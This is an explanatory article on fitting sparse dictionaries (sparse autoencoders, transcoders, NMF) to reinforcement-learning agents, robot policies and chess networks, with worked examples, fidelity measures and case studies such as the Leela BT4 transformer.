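# Sparse dictionary learning on reinforcement-learning agents and world models: finding concepts without labels

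## What is a sparse dictionary, and how is one fitted to an agent?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for rewriting a neural network's internal activity as a short sum of learned directions. The dictionary is the whole set of directions, often thousands, and the method is called "sparse" because it uses only a few of them to describe any one input. Researchers use it to look for a network's concepts when they don't know in advance what those concepts might be. Since 2023, most of this research has dealt with language models. A smaller and newer body of work applies the technique to agents (networks that play games or control robot arms) and world models (networks trained to predict how an environment changes).

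### Agents, activations and labels

An agent receives an observation, chooses an action, then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a small, fairly typical agent. It observes a maze as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and can either move in one of four directions or do nothing. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error from a numerical reward, here 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese.

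An agent's policy turns an observation into a choice of action. Many agents also compute a value, an estimate of the reward still to come, and the two outputs usually share most of the network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes an agent that learned a box-pushing puzzle by reinforcement learning. Its stack of recurrent convolutional layers feeds 256 hidden units, from which one linear layer computes the policy and another computes the value. The Ms. Pac-Man players in DuPlessie's *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* are instead deep Q networks, which output an estimated value for each of nine joystick positions. Their policy is to choose the position with the highest value.

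A network's layers turn an observation into an output. The numbers that a layer produces for one input, treated as a vector, are its activation. A concept here is a property of a situation that a person or a program can state and check, such as "a box stands on a target". Researchers have an established way to find out whether activations carry a concept, which is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations. Probes need labelled examples. In Sokoban, for instance, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each square of the board a label that records whether the agent will step onto that square later and, if so, from which direction. The game supplies only images and rewards, so the researchers had to define this label themselves and work it out from the moves that followed.

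In a simulator, a program can compute millions of such labels, but somebody still has to think of the concept first. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that using a fixed list of concepts for an image classifier presupposes that the network encodes them, which nobody can know beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that simpler tools tend to work better when the researcher already knows the concept. They cite a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on dictionary features did no better than classifiers built on the original activations. In their view, a dictionary is valuable for listing concepts that nobody specified.

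### Superposition

Researchers use a dictionary because the individual numbers in an activation don't each stand for one concept, so reading them one at a time doesn't work. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more features than that if their directions overlap.

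Directions that overlap interfere with each other. Take two directions in the plane, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so a quantity present at strength 2 along the second adds 1.2 to the value a later layer computes along the first. This interference does little harm as long as the two quantities are rarely present together. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore treat sparsity as a condition for superposition, because without it interference cancels the gain from storing more quantities. Overlap also means that a single neuron takes part in several directions and responds to unrelated things.

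Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to robots in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They reason that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so a quantity such as the gripper's next movement is spread over several coordinates, and each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for trained agents. DuPlessie describes it as proven in toy models and conjectured in many large ones, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) introduces it conditionally. A small game-playing network may have enough room for all the quantities it needs to track. In the Sokoban agent, every interpretable feature that a dictionary found could already be read from a single channel (one of the parallel maps in a convolutional layer, with a number for each location).

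### The sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that takes in an activation x of d numbers and tries to output the same activation, by way of a much longer list f of m numbers, nearly all of them zero:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of D, each weighted by its entry in f, to give the reconstruction x̂. Each column is a direction in activation space. A feature is one dictionary entry, made up of a column of D and the corresponding number in f, which is the feature's strength on a given input.

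Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make this loss small over a large set of recorded activations, while the agent itself stays frozen:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training could lower the penalty without changing anything else by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing each column's length at one. Ahmed and colleagues instead multiply each strength by the length of its column before adding it to the penalty.

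The loss has no term for concepts, rewards or game outcomes, so the dictionary is fitted without labels, though researchers often use labels later to select, name or test features. Some studies modify the method slightly. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that infers hidden rules in a sorting game, and added a third term to the loss that trains the list f to predict the agent's action scores as well.

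The 2023 work by Cunningham and colleagues is by now history. It used two small language models, and its encoder was just the decoder matrix turned on its side. The idea underneath is older still: Olshausen and Field described sparse coding with more directions than dimensions in 1997. Much recent work drops the L1 penalty in favour of a rule that Makhzani and Frey published in 2014, called top-k:

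f = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it. Another reason to use TopK, according to DuPlessie, is that it avoids the shrinkage that penalties cause. The example below shows where shrinkage comes from.

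Two relatives of the SAE come up repeatedly in work on agents. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is the older one. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix A, and NMF looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UCᵀ, with no negative entry in U or C.

The columns of C are the directions, and each row of U holds their strengths for one input. NMF has no encoder, so finding the strengths for a new activation means solving a small fitting problem. It also suits only activations without negative values, such as ReLU outputs. Schrodi and colleagues present NMF, clustering, principal component analysis and SAEs as the same minimisation of ‖A − UCᵀ‖² under different constraints.

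A transcoder keeps the SAE's encoder and changes the target. If x enters a layer and y comes out, the loss is

L = ‖y − (Df(x) + b)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation, while a transcoder learns to compute a layer's output from its input. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the layer when researchers trace how the network produced an output. Work on chess engines has added contrastive SAEs, which learn from pairs of game continuations, and Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers.

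### A worked example

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation to describe is (1.2, 1.6).

The first two entries together rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly, as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 2.8. The third entry rebuilds it alone, as 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 2. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the loss is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total strength. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single entry, so the single entry is the better fit under this penalty.

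The loss can go slightly lower. At strength s, the third entry leaves an error of (2 − s)² and adds a penalty of 0.1s. Their sum is smallest at s = 1.95, where the loss is 0.1975. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the reconstruction slightly too short because shortening it reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

The encoder has to learn to select the right entries in a single step, and taking the activation's inner product with each direction isn't enough. The three inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If the encoder used them as strengths, all three entries would switch on and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice what it should be. Top-k with k = 1 keeps only the 2.0 and reconstructs the activation exactly. With k = 2 it keeps 2.0 and 1.6 and overshoots. This is one reason to let the encoder's rows differ from the decoder's columns. For example, a row of (1, −0.75)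 for the first entry gives zero on (1.2, 1.6) but still responds fully to an activation that lies along (1, 0).

The single entry is the better description if the network really has one quantity along (0.6, 0.8). But the network might instead store "a key is visible" along (1, 0) and "a locked door is visible" along (0, 1). If every room with a key in the agent's experience also has a door, the activations look exactly the same as in the first case. For two perpendicular quantities with strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b with separate entries and √(a² + b²) with a merged one, which is always less. So the dictionary may well learn a single "key and door" entry, even though the network represents the two separately.

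Adding rooms with a key and no door doesn't fully fix this problem. Training can then learn one entry for the pair and another for the key alone, which still gives a lower sparsity penalty than separate entries for key and door, as long as the door never appears without the key. The entry along (1, 0) would look like a key detector but stay inactive in every room that has both a key and a door.

Such coincidences are common with agents, because the rules of the game and the agent's own habits determine what occurs together. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studies an agent trained by reinforcement learning on Heist, a game with generated mazes. The locks force the agent to take the blue key first, then the green, then the red. In ordinary play, "the blue key is gone" and "the green key comes next" become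 true at the same moment, and more games of the same kind won't show one without the other. The thesis used custom mazes without locks to see what the agent did when it could reach any key directly.

### Which vector to describe

In a language model, the natural unit is the activation at one word or word fragment. An agent has several possible units, and the choice affects which concepts a feature can represent.

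Each layer of the Sokoban agent keeps a recurrent state, a memory carried from one step to the next, with 32 numbers for every square of a 10 by 10 board. The researchers treated the 32 numbers for each square as one vector and used the same dictionary for all squares. Each feature therefore gives a map of the squares where it is active, which a person can compare with the board. Because the state carries over between steps, a feature can also reflect something the network computed some moves ago.

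The Heist thesis did the same with an ordinary convolutional network. Its SAE consists of 1x1 convolutions, so it applies the same encoder and decoder to the channels at each location separately. The design follows earlier work on image classifiers, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), in which SAE features responded to curve orientations that no single neuron covered. A concept such as "more boxes than free targets" depends on the whole board, so a dictionary applied to one location at a time can find it only if the network has already copied that information to the location.

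DuPlessie instead used a layer of 512 numbers that summarises the whole screen. One vector per frame suits concepts about the overall situation, but it loses information about where things are on the screen. A third option is to average the vectors from all locations into one. This dilutes small features, so a feature active on only one of 200 image patches contributes a two-hundredth of its strength to the mean.

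That matters for vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They are usually trained on human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Internally, they hold a sequence of tokens, each representing an image patch, a word of the instruction or part of the coming action. Ahmed and colleagues fit their dictionary to individual tokens rather than to an average. They think averaging partly explains an earlier finding that few VLA features are general, but they also changed how features are named, so their results don't isolate the effect of averaging. Because most tokens in a frame are image patches, which could take up most of the dictionary, they make it several times wider than the layer to leave entries for words and actions too.

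Tan and colleagues chose each vector by its role in the agent's decisions. The agent picks a column, then a row, then a bucket, and they saved the activation at the token where it makes each pick.

| Study | One vector is | Numbers in it | Dictionary entries | Active per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* | one board square in a layer's recurrent state | 32 | 512 to 2,048 | 4 to 16, set by top-k |
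| DuPlessie, Ms. Pac-Man | one whole frame | 512 | 2,048 | 50, set by top-k |
| Ahmed and colleagues, the robot policy OpenVLA | one token | 4,096 | 16,384 | about 50 on average |
| Ahmed and colleagues, action part of the robot policy LingBot-VLA | one token of the action part | 768 | 3,072 | 78 to 90 on average |

How to prepare the activation vectors is also a choice. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that all activations shared a constant offset that made up 88 to 95% of their length. Until they subtracted it, no value of λ gave a dictionary with about fifty active features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), another study of robot policies, subtracts each activation's mean from its entries and then scales the activation to length one. This evens out differences between layers and inputs, but it also discards any information in an activation's overall level. In the Heist agent,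 adding the same constant to every entry in one layer was enough to send the agent to the green key instead of the blue one, and subtracting the mean would remove that shift.

### Data from the agent's own play

A researcher needs many activations to fit a dictionary. For an agent, these nearly always come from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the agent acting in its environment. DuPlessie trained 24 Ms. Pac-Man networks, froze them, let each play 20,000 more games and fitted one SAE to each network. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) fitted a top-k dictionary of 2,048 entries to activations from 500 runs of a robot policy.

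Successive frames in a rollout are nearly identical. The Ms. Pac-Man networks act only on every fifth frame for this reason, and even then a corridor looks much the same from one decision to the next. A large number of vectors can therefore make the data seem to cover much more than they do. For one task on the physical robot (placing a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot), Ahmed and colleagues had 1.73 million vectors from the main part of the network, but these came from only 19 attempts.

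The same correlation can spoil a test on held-out data. If a researcher shuffles the frames and sets some aside, nearly every held-out frame has a close neighbour in the fitting set. It is sounder to hold out whole episodes. Ahmed and colleagues used both kinds of split for OpenVLA. They fitted the dictionary on even-numbered frames, chose names using odd-numbered frames from the same episodes, and checked on separate episodes whether the names still held.

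Rollouts can also miss situations the agent rarely reaches. An agent that avoids ghosts well produces few frames in which a ghost is about to catch it, and such rare frames add so little to the average loss that the dictionary may not learn to represent them. These may be the situations a researcher most wants to understand. DuPlessie observed that the Ms. Pac-Man networks made avoidable mistakes slightly more often in states unlike those they usually reached. A dictionary fitted to their play also describes those states least reliably.

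Researchers can deliberately add variety to the data. DuPlessie kept a 25% chance at each decision that the game would repeat the previous action but turned off fully random moves, so the games varied while still resembling the agent's normal play. Ahmed and colleagues moved and turned the objects in front of one very reliable robot policy until about 30% of its attempts failed. Both methods add only situations near the agent's usual behavior.

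### Measuring fidelity

Four measures describe how faithfully a dictionary reproduces the activations. The first is variance explained:

1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction that always returns the average scores 0. Scores below zero are possible. Ahmed and colleagues ran into them with the robot policy π0.5 in simulation, where at about fifty active features the dictionary did worse than the plain average in four of the six places they tried, and they settled for more active features. On OpenVLA the dictionary for one group of tasks left 19.5% of the variance unexplained on the frames used for fitting and 22.3% from starting positions it had not seen. The gap is small, but only the second figure describes new situations.

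Subtracting the average in the formula matters because the activations share an offset that makes up 88 to 95% of each one's length. Without the subtraction, a dictionary that returned only this offset would account for 77 to 90% of the squared length and seem to fit well.

The second measure is the average number of active features per vector. Variance explained means little without it, because more active features always make reconstruction easier. The width of the layer matters too. In the Sokoban agent, eight active features describe a vector of 32 numbers, or one feature for every four numbers. In OpenVLA, about fifty describe a vector of 4,096, or roughly one for every eighty. The same variance explained would be a much stronger result for OpenVLA.

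The third is the share of dead features, which are entries that never or almost never become active. In DuPlessie's SAEs, roughly 70 to 85% of the 2,048 entries were dead, whereas earlier work on a language model found 10 to 50% that were dead or nearly dead. DuPlessie counted dead features over 2,500 games, so an entry for a very rare situation would be counted as dead if that situation didn't come up in those games.

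Dead features waste space and make the live ones activate more often. With k at 50, the average entry is active on 50/2,048 of the frames, or 2.4%. If three quarters of the entries are dead, the remaining 512 are each active on nearly 10% of frames on average. DuPlessie regards features above about 10% as unlikely to make sense to a person. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer than 512 entries were live, so most of these dictionaries had fewer live entries than the layer has neurons. *Beyond Task Success* uses a common remedy, an extra term in the loss that trains inactive entries to reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed. High death rates aren't inevitable in agents, since Ahmed and colleagues found no unused entries on the physical robot.

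The fourth measure, task score kept, is the agent's score when the researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction at every step of play, as a percentage of its normal score. This can reveal losses that variance explained misses, since a direction with little variance may still affect which way the agent turns. In the Heist thesis, the agent kept 99.6% of its score with one layer replaced and 102% with another. The extra 2% is probably chance variation between games. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports a similar swap in a network trained without reinforcement learning to write out maze solutions, and the network's behaviour did not change. But a high percentage may only mean that the agent hardly needs the layer, or that the task is too easy for small errors to lower the score.

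None of the four measures shows that the features mean anything. Any full set of perpendicular axes, together with their opposites, reconstructs every activation exactly, in any orientation. Requiring sparsity rules out most of these solutions, but several can remain.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, use a small example to show how different sets of concepts can fit the same data. A layer shows pattern u half the time and pattern v half the time. On one account, concepts A and B are equally common, and A always produces u while B always produces v. On the other, A is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while B is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both accounts predict the same activations, but when v appears, B is certain to be the concept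 present on the first account, while A and B are equally likely on the second.

In practice, as they also point out, the same SAE can learn different features from the same data when training starts from different random numbers. The severity of this problem seems to vary. Two dictionaries that Ahmed and colleagues fitted to OpenVLA from different starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features, though the features that get named tend to be the ones that are easiest to find again.

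Even a stable and accurate dictionary can split one continuous quantity into many separate entries. The loss is designed for features that each have one direction and a strength, and an angle doesn't fit that form. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that SAEs on an image classifier used a separate entry for each range of a curve's orientation, although the network represents orientation as one continuous loop. Much of what an agent has to track, such as the bearing of a target or the opening of a gripper, is also continuous.

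A sparse dictionary can reconstruct an agent's activations accurately without making them easier to interpret. The SAEs fitted to the Heist agent explained close to 100% of the variance and preserved the agent's score, but they revealed no structure beyond what the original channels had already shown. Single features could still send the agent towards several different objects, depending on how strongly the researchers activated them. Because of results like this, some studies fit the same kind of dictionary to an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

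Feature 63 in one of DuPlessie's dictionaries is a clearer failure, because it combines two concepts. It is active on 0.56% of frames, which fall into two groups. In the more common group, it pushes the agent up and to the right, towards a power-up in the corner. In the other, it keeps the agent moving right, where the agent can eat a ghost. The dictionary had room to store the two concepts separately, since most of its entries were dead, and DuPlessie leaves the cause open.

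## What have dictionaries found inside chess engines?

Chess is convenient for testing dictionary methods because a short program can check many chess concepts directly from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces at once or whether anything defends a square. Researchers who think a feature represents such a concept can count how often the two match, and strong players can judge features that are harder to capture in a rule.

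DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, learned chess by playing against themselves. In these games, a tree search looks ahead through possible moves, guided by the network's policy and value outputs. The network then learns to predict how often the search tried each move and who won. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer* that some Leela networks learn only from stored games of an earlier reinforcement-learning run, so they use reinforcement learning only indirectly. The Maia networks, from the University of Toronto, learned without reinforcement learning, by predicting the moves that people made on the chess site Lichess. In every case, the dictionary describes the network's activations, not the search.

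### AlphaZero's squares

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mostly trained probes for chess concepts that people had already defined, but they also used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to look for concepts missing from their list.

AlphaZero's network is a stack of 20 convolutional blocks. Each block outputs 256 channels on an 8 by 8 grid matching the board, so every square has a vector of 256 non-negative numbers. McGrath and colleagues collected these vectors from 10,000 positions and used NMF to describe them with 36 factors per block, or 720 in total. They then drew the factors' strengths on the board for 50 randomly chosen positions and looked for patterns.

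The interpretable factors mostly concern where pieces can move. One represents the player's diagonal moves and another the opponent's. In the first block, the diagonal moves represented are at most three squares long and only go towards the upper right of the board, so the network seems to need several blocks to compute where a bishop can go. That fits its design, since each convolution only combines neighbouring squares. In the third block, a factor counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help to calculate exchanges. Another factor seems to mark good moves for the player. In one position it highlights d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

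Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the vector at a location may no longer describe the corresponding square, or that a factor may be too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier blocks. The number of factors is a serious limit. If a layer holds more concepts than its 256 channels, 36 factors can't represent each concept separately, and a late factor may be a mixture of several.

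Even the interpretations of the readable factors are provisional. McGrath and colleagues checked them by eye and found that they held in most of the sampled positions, but they say an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input and seeing whether the factor responds as expected.

### Comparing good and worse continuations

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for features of plans in convolutional Leela networks, rather than features of the present position, such as where a bishop can go. The method extends earlier work on AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted concepts by comparing lines of play and then taught those concepts to grandmasters.

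The procedure starts from a position called the root. Poupart uses the network's outputs to choose a good continuation of a few moves, and samples a worse one with the best moves excluded. Poupart then joins the activation at the root to the activation at a position on the good continuation, and does the same for the worse one. This gives a pair of vectors with the same first half.

The same SAE encodes both vectors. Its dictionary has two parts: common features, with strengths c, are meant to describe what the two vectors share, and differentiating features, with strengths d, are meant to describe what sets them apart. An extra term in the loss enforces this division:

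L = ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus sign marks the good continuation and the minus sign the worse one. The first part adds up the differences in each common feature's strength between the two continuations, so it is smallest when the strengths match. The second part multiplies each differentiating feature's strength on one side by its strength on the other and adds up the products. A differentiating feature with strengths 2 and 3 adds 6 to the loss, while one with strengths 2 and 0 adds nothing. Training therefore favours differentiating features that are active on only one side.

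The loss has two more terms besides this one and the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. One trains the common features alone to reconstruct the root activation, so that information about the root collects in them. The other trains a linear classifier to tell from the differentiating features whether a continuation is the good one. The classifier needs labels, but they come from the network's own preferences, not from positions marked by hand.

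Poupart sampled continuations from 200,000 positions in computer tournament games. The dictionary has 2,048 entries and explains 81% of the variance. It is not very sparse, because on average 73 entries are active for an activation of 256 numbers, which is more than one entry for every four numbers.

If the division had worked, a classifier would easily separate good continuations from worse ones using the differentiating features and do no better than chance using the common ones. On new positions, Poupart's classifiers reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Random guessing scores 0.5 when half the continuations are good. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the paper's table shows the differentiating ones ahead. The table's order is the one the design was meant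 to produce, but the gap is only about 0.03, and even all the features together barely distinguish a good continuation from a worse one.

Other checks found 153 common features that were almost never active and 119 differentiating features that were active more than 10% of the time. One feature responded mainly to the corner square a1. Others had memorised part of the training data. They were active across nearly the whole board on one particular continuation and inactive elsewhere, which Poupart compares to a lookup table.

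Poupart illustrates the dictionary with one feature for piece safety and another for rook threats. In one position the rook feature marks a square from which a rook can give check, and in another it marks a knight that a rook can capture. Poupart calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how many features are readable. Neither example involves comparing two continuations, although that was the purpose of the design.

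### A dictionary for every layer of Leela

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the whole of BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 blocks. BT4 represents each square by 1,024 numbers. In each block, an attention layer moves information between squares, and then a feed-forward layer processes each square separately.

BT4 is strong even without search. It solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles in a single pass through the network. It also won all five games against a player rated above 2100 on the Elo scale, which runs from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans.

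Lin and colleagues fitted a transcoder to each feed-forward layer. For the attention layers they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which splits attention into many small units. A Lorsa feature's strength on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the activation of square j, and w is a learned direction that reads a single number from it. Aᵢⱼ is the weight that square i gives to square j, and these weights add up to 1. The feature adds a fixed direction, multiplied by zᵢ, to the activation of square i. Because a Lorsa feature moves only one number, while an ordinary attention head moves many, the feature's strength can be split into a contribution from each square. For example, if a feature has strength 3 on h7, 2.8 of that might come from a bishop on d3.

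Each of the 30 dictionaries has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. Training used 800 million tokens, one per square, equivalent to 12.5 million positions. The positions came from human games on Lichess, while BT4 learned from engine games, so the dictionaries may miss features that matter mainly in engine games. The variance explained was above 60% in every layer and lowest for the Lorsas in the middle of the network, so more than a third may be unexplained in some layers.

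Three chess players rated how consistent each unit's active squares were on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing the type of unit. Transcoder features scored 4.15 on average, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own feed-forward neurons 2.05. To keep the comparison blind, Lin and colleagues hid where each Lorsa feature's signal came from, which may have lowered the Lorsa scores. The players also rated how complex the patterns were, and the averages were only 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for Lorsa features. The dictionary features are clearly easier to interpret than the neurons, but a typical interpretable feature seems fairly simple.

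Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of 21 features and tested each rule with a program. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy its rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active. A feature counts as active above 10% of its maximum strength. The table lists eight of the 21 features, with blocks numbered from 0 to 14.

| Name of the feature | Type and block | Precision | Recall |
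|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The player's own pawn | transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that the player's pawn can take | transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | Lorsa, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A checkmate target for the player's queen or rook | transcoder, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
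| A square of the same colour as the king's square | Lorsa, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| The starting square of the preferred move | transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The perfect scores in block 0 are expected, since the input already gives the type of piece on each square. The features for captures and bishop moves are better evidence, because the network has to compute those relations. Tactical features score lower, with precision between about 65% and 75% for the four transcoder features. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to their method, which counts weak activity on irrelevant squares as an error. Some rules are also looser than the feature names suggest. The rule for "checkmate target", for instance, requires only that the queen or rook can give check from that square.

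These 21 features come from a total of 491,520. Lin and colleagues present them as a collection of interpretable features, so we can't use the features' scores to estimate how much of the dictionary is interpretable.

### When a name is too broad

The low recall figures are harder to interpret. The feature for a move's starting square is active on only 1.7% of starting squares. Although 88% of its activations are correct, it is active too rarely to be what the network generally uses to represent where a move starts.

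Lin and colleagues explain this by feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one broad concept among several narrower features. For example, there might be separate features for moves that start from a castled king's position and moves that start from the middle of the board, and "starting square" would be too broad a label for either. Lin and colleagues also mention absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases and the general one doesn't activate on them, like the key detector in the worked example above.

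Both explanations fit the numbers, but low recall can also mean that the feature's name is wrong. For example, half the board consists of squares of the king's colour, but the feature named for them is active on fewer than one in ten. The real concept may be whatever distinguishes those few squares, with the colour a side effect. A feature about bishops could pass the same test, because a bishop stays on squares of one colour. To confirm splitting, one would look for the missing sibling features and check that together they cover the rest of the squares. A program can do that in chess because it can mark every square that satisfies the rule.

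### A missed checkmate

Lin and colleagues also traced how features lead to a particular move. They subtracted each active feature's contribution from the activation in turn (called ablation) and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features (200 in their main example), then ablated the earlier ones again and measured the effect on later ones. They linked two features when the effect exceeded a tenth of the later feature's strength, and called the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. They made all these changes inside the original network, so the dictionaries' reconstruction errors didn't build up from layer to layer.

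In the main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3 (Qxh7), because the bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7, in which a pawn takes a knight with check, and 26.1% for Qxd7, another queen capture. The table shows what happened to Qxh7 when Lin and colleagues changed the network or the board.

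| Change | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the signal from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Subtract the same three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy an "opponent's rook defends this" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Ablate the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

The bishop features are Lorsa features in blocks 1, 7 and 8 that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that signal lowers the probability of Qxh7 by only about five percentage points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the information over many layers, so other features make up for the loss. As evidence, they report that the three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

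Subtracting the features at double strength nearly eliminates the move, but it reverses the bishop signal in the activation rather than just removing it, and a reversed signal may never occur in ordinary play. The result shows that the direction matters for Qxh7, but the smaller drop is a better measure of how much these three features contribute.

The rook test is more convincing. Black's rook on f7 defends the knight on g7, and the knight blocks its way to h7. As its name implies, the feature is active on g7 and not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature to h7, the probability of the capture fell by two thirds. A feature for the queen's target square disappeared from h7, and the "checkmate target" feature there weakened by 31.5%. These changes would be expected if the rook really did defend h7, because it could then take the queen.

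When the pawn on g2 is removed, BT4 finds the checkmate it had missed. Ablating the "own pawn" feature on that square has almost the same effect as removing the pawn, which is strong evidence that the feature is labeled correctly.

According to Lin and colleagues, the pawn matters because it protects the queen on h3 and stands in front of White's king. They argue that the network overvalues this security and becomes less sensitive to a forced win. To test this, they changed the later features that should carry the effect. Steering (pushing a feature's strength up or down while the network runs) against a feature for queen exchanges raised Qxh7 by 3.6 points. Copying a rook-threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered fxg7 by 3.2 points.

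These effects are tiny compared with the 62-point rise from ablating the pawn feature. One also doesn't fit part of the account: steering against the queen-exchange feature also raised Qxd7, by 2 points, whereas ablating the pawn feature cut it from 26.1% to 0.3%. Most of the pawn feature's influence must therefore run through other features, and the security explanation remains a guess.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found broader evidence of excessive caution in an earlier Leela transformer, T82, without using a dictionary. They passed each layer's activations straight to the policy output to see which move the network would choose at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Later layers increasingly favoured safety over attack, and steering against this tendency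 recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

This result covers thousands of positions, but Sandmann and colleagues chose the concepts in advance, including king safety and threats. The other candidate concepts came from the dictionary itself, but for only one position. The failures are also only loosely similar. T82 replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of its lost puzzles, whereas fxg7 is not a quiet move, because it takes a piece and gives check.

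### Separate features for separate moves

To look for patterns beyond single positions, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% expected for two random sets. The overlap was 1.63%, or about three features, when the network strongly preferred one move, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

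Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 works out its candidate moves largely in parallel. Ablations support this, since removing a feature changes later features for the same move much more than features for the other move. In positions with a clear favourite, the average effect was 67.1% for the same move and 1.8% for the other. However, feature splitting could exaggerate this separation. If the dictionary has several narrow features for one concept, two moves can rely on that concept and still share no feature.

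In later blocks, the influential features are also concentrated on the squares where a move starts and ends. BT4's design more or less requires this, because its policy output computes a move's score from exactly those two squares.

Some pathways include moves further ahead. In one position, BT4 correctly sacrifices a knight on g6, which leads to mate by a rook on h4. Features for the rook attack are active on h4 before the knight has moved, and Lorsa features carry that information back to g6. Earlier work had already found look-ahead in T82 with probes and ablations. The dictionary also revealed the intermediate steps, which Lin and colleagues could name one by one.

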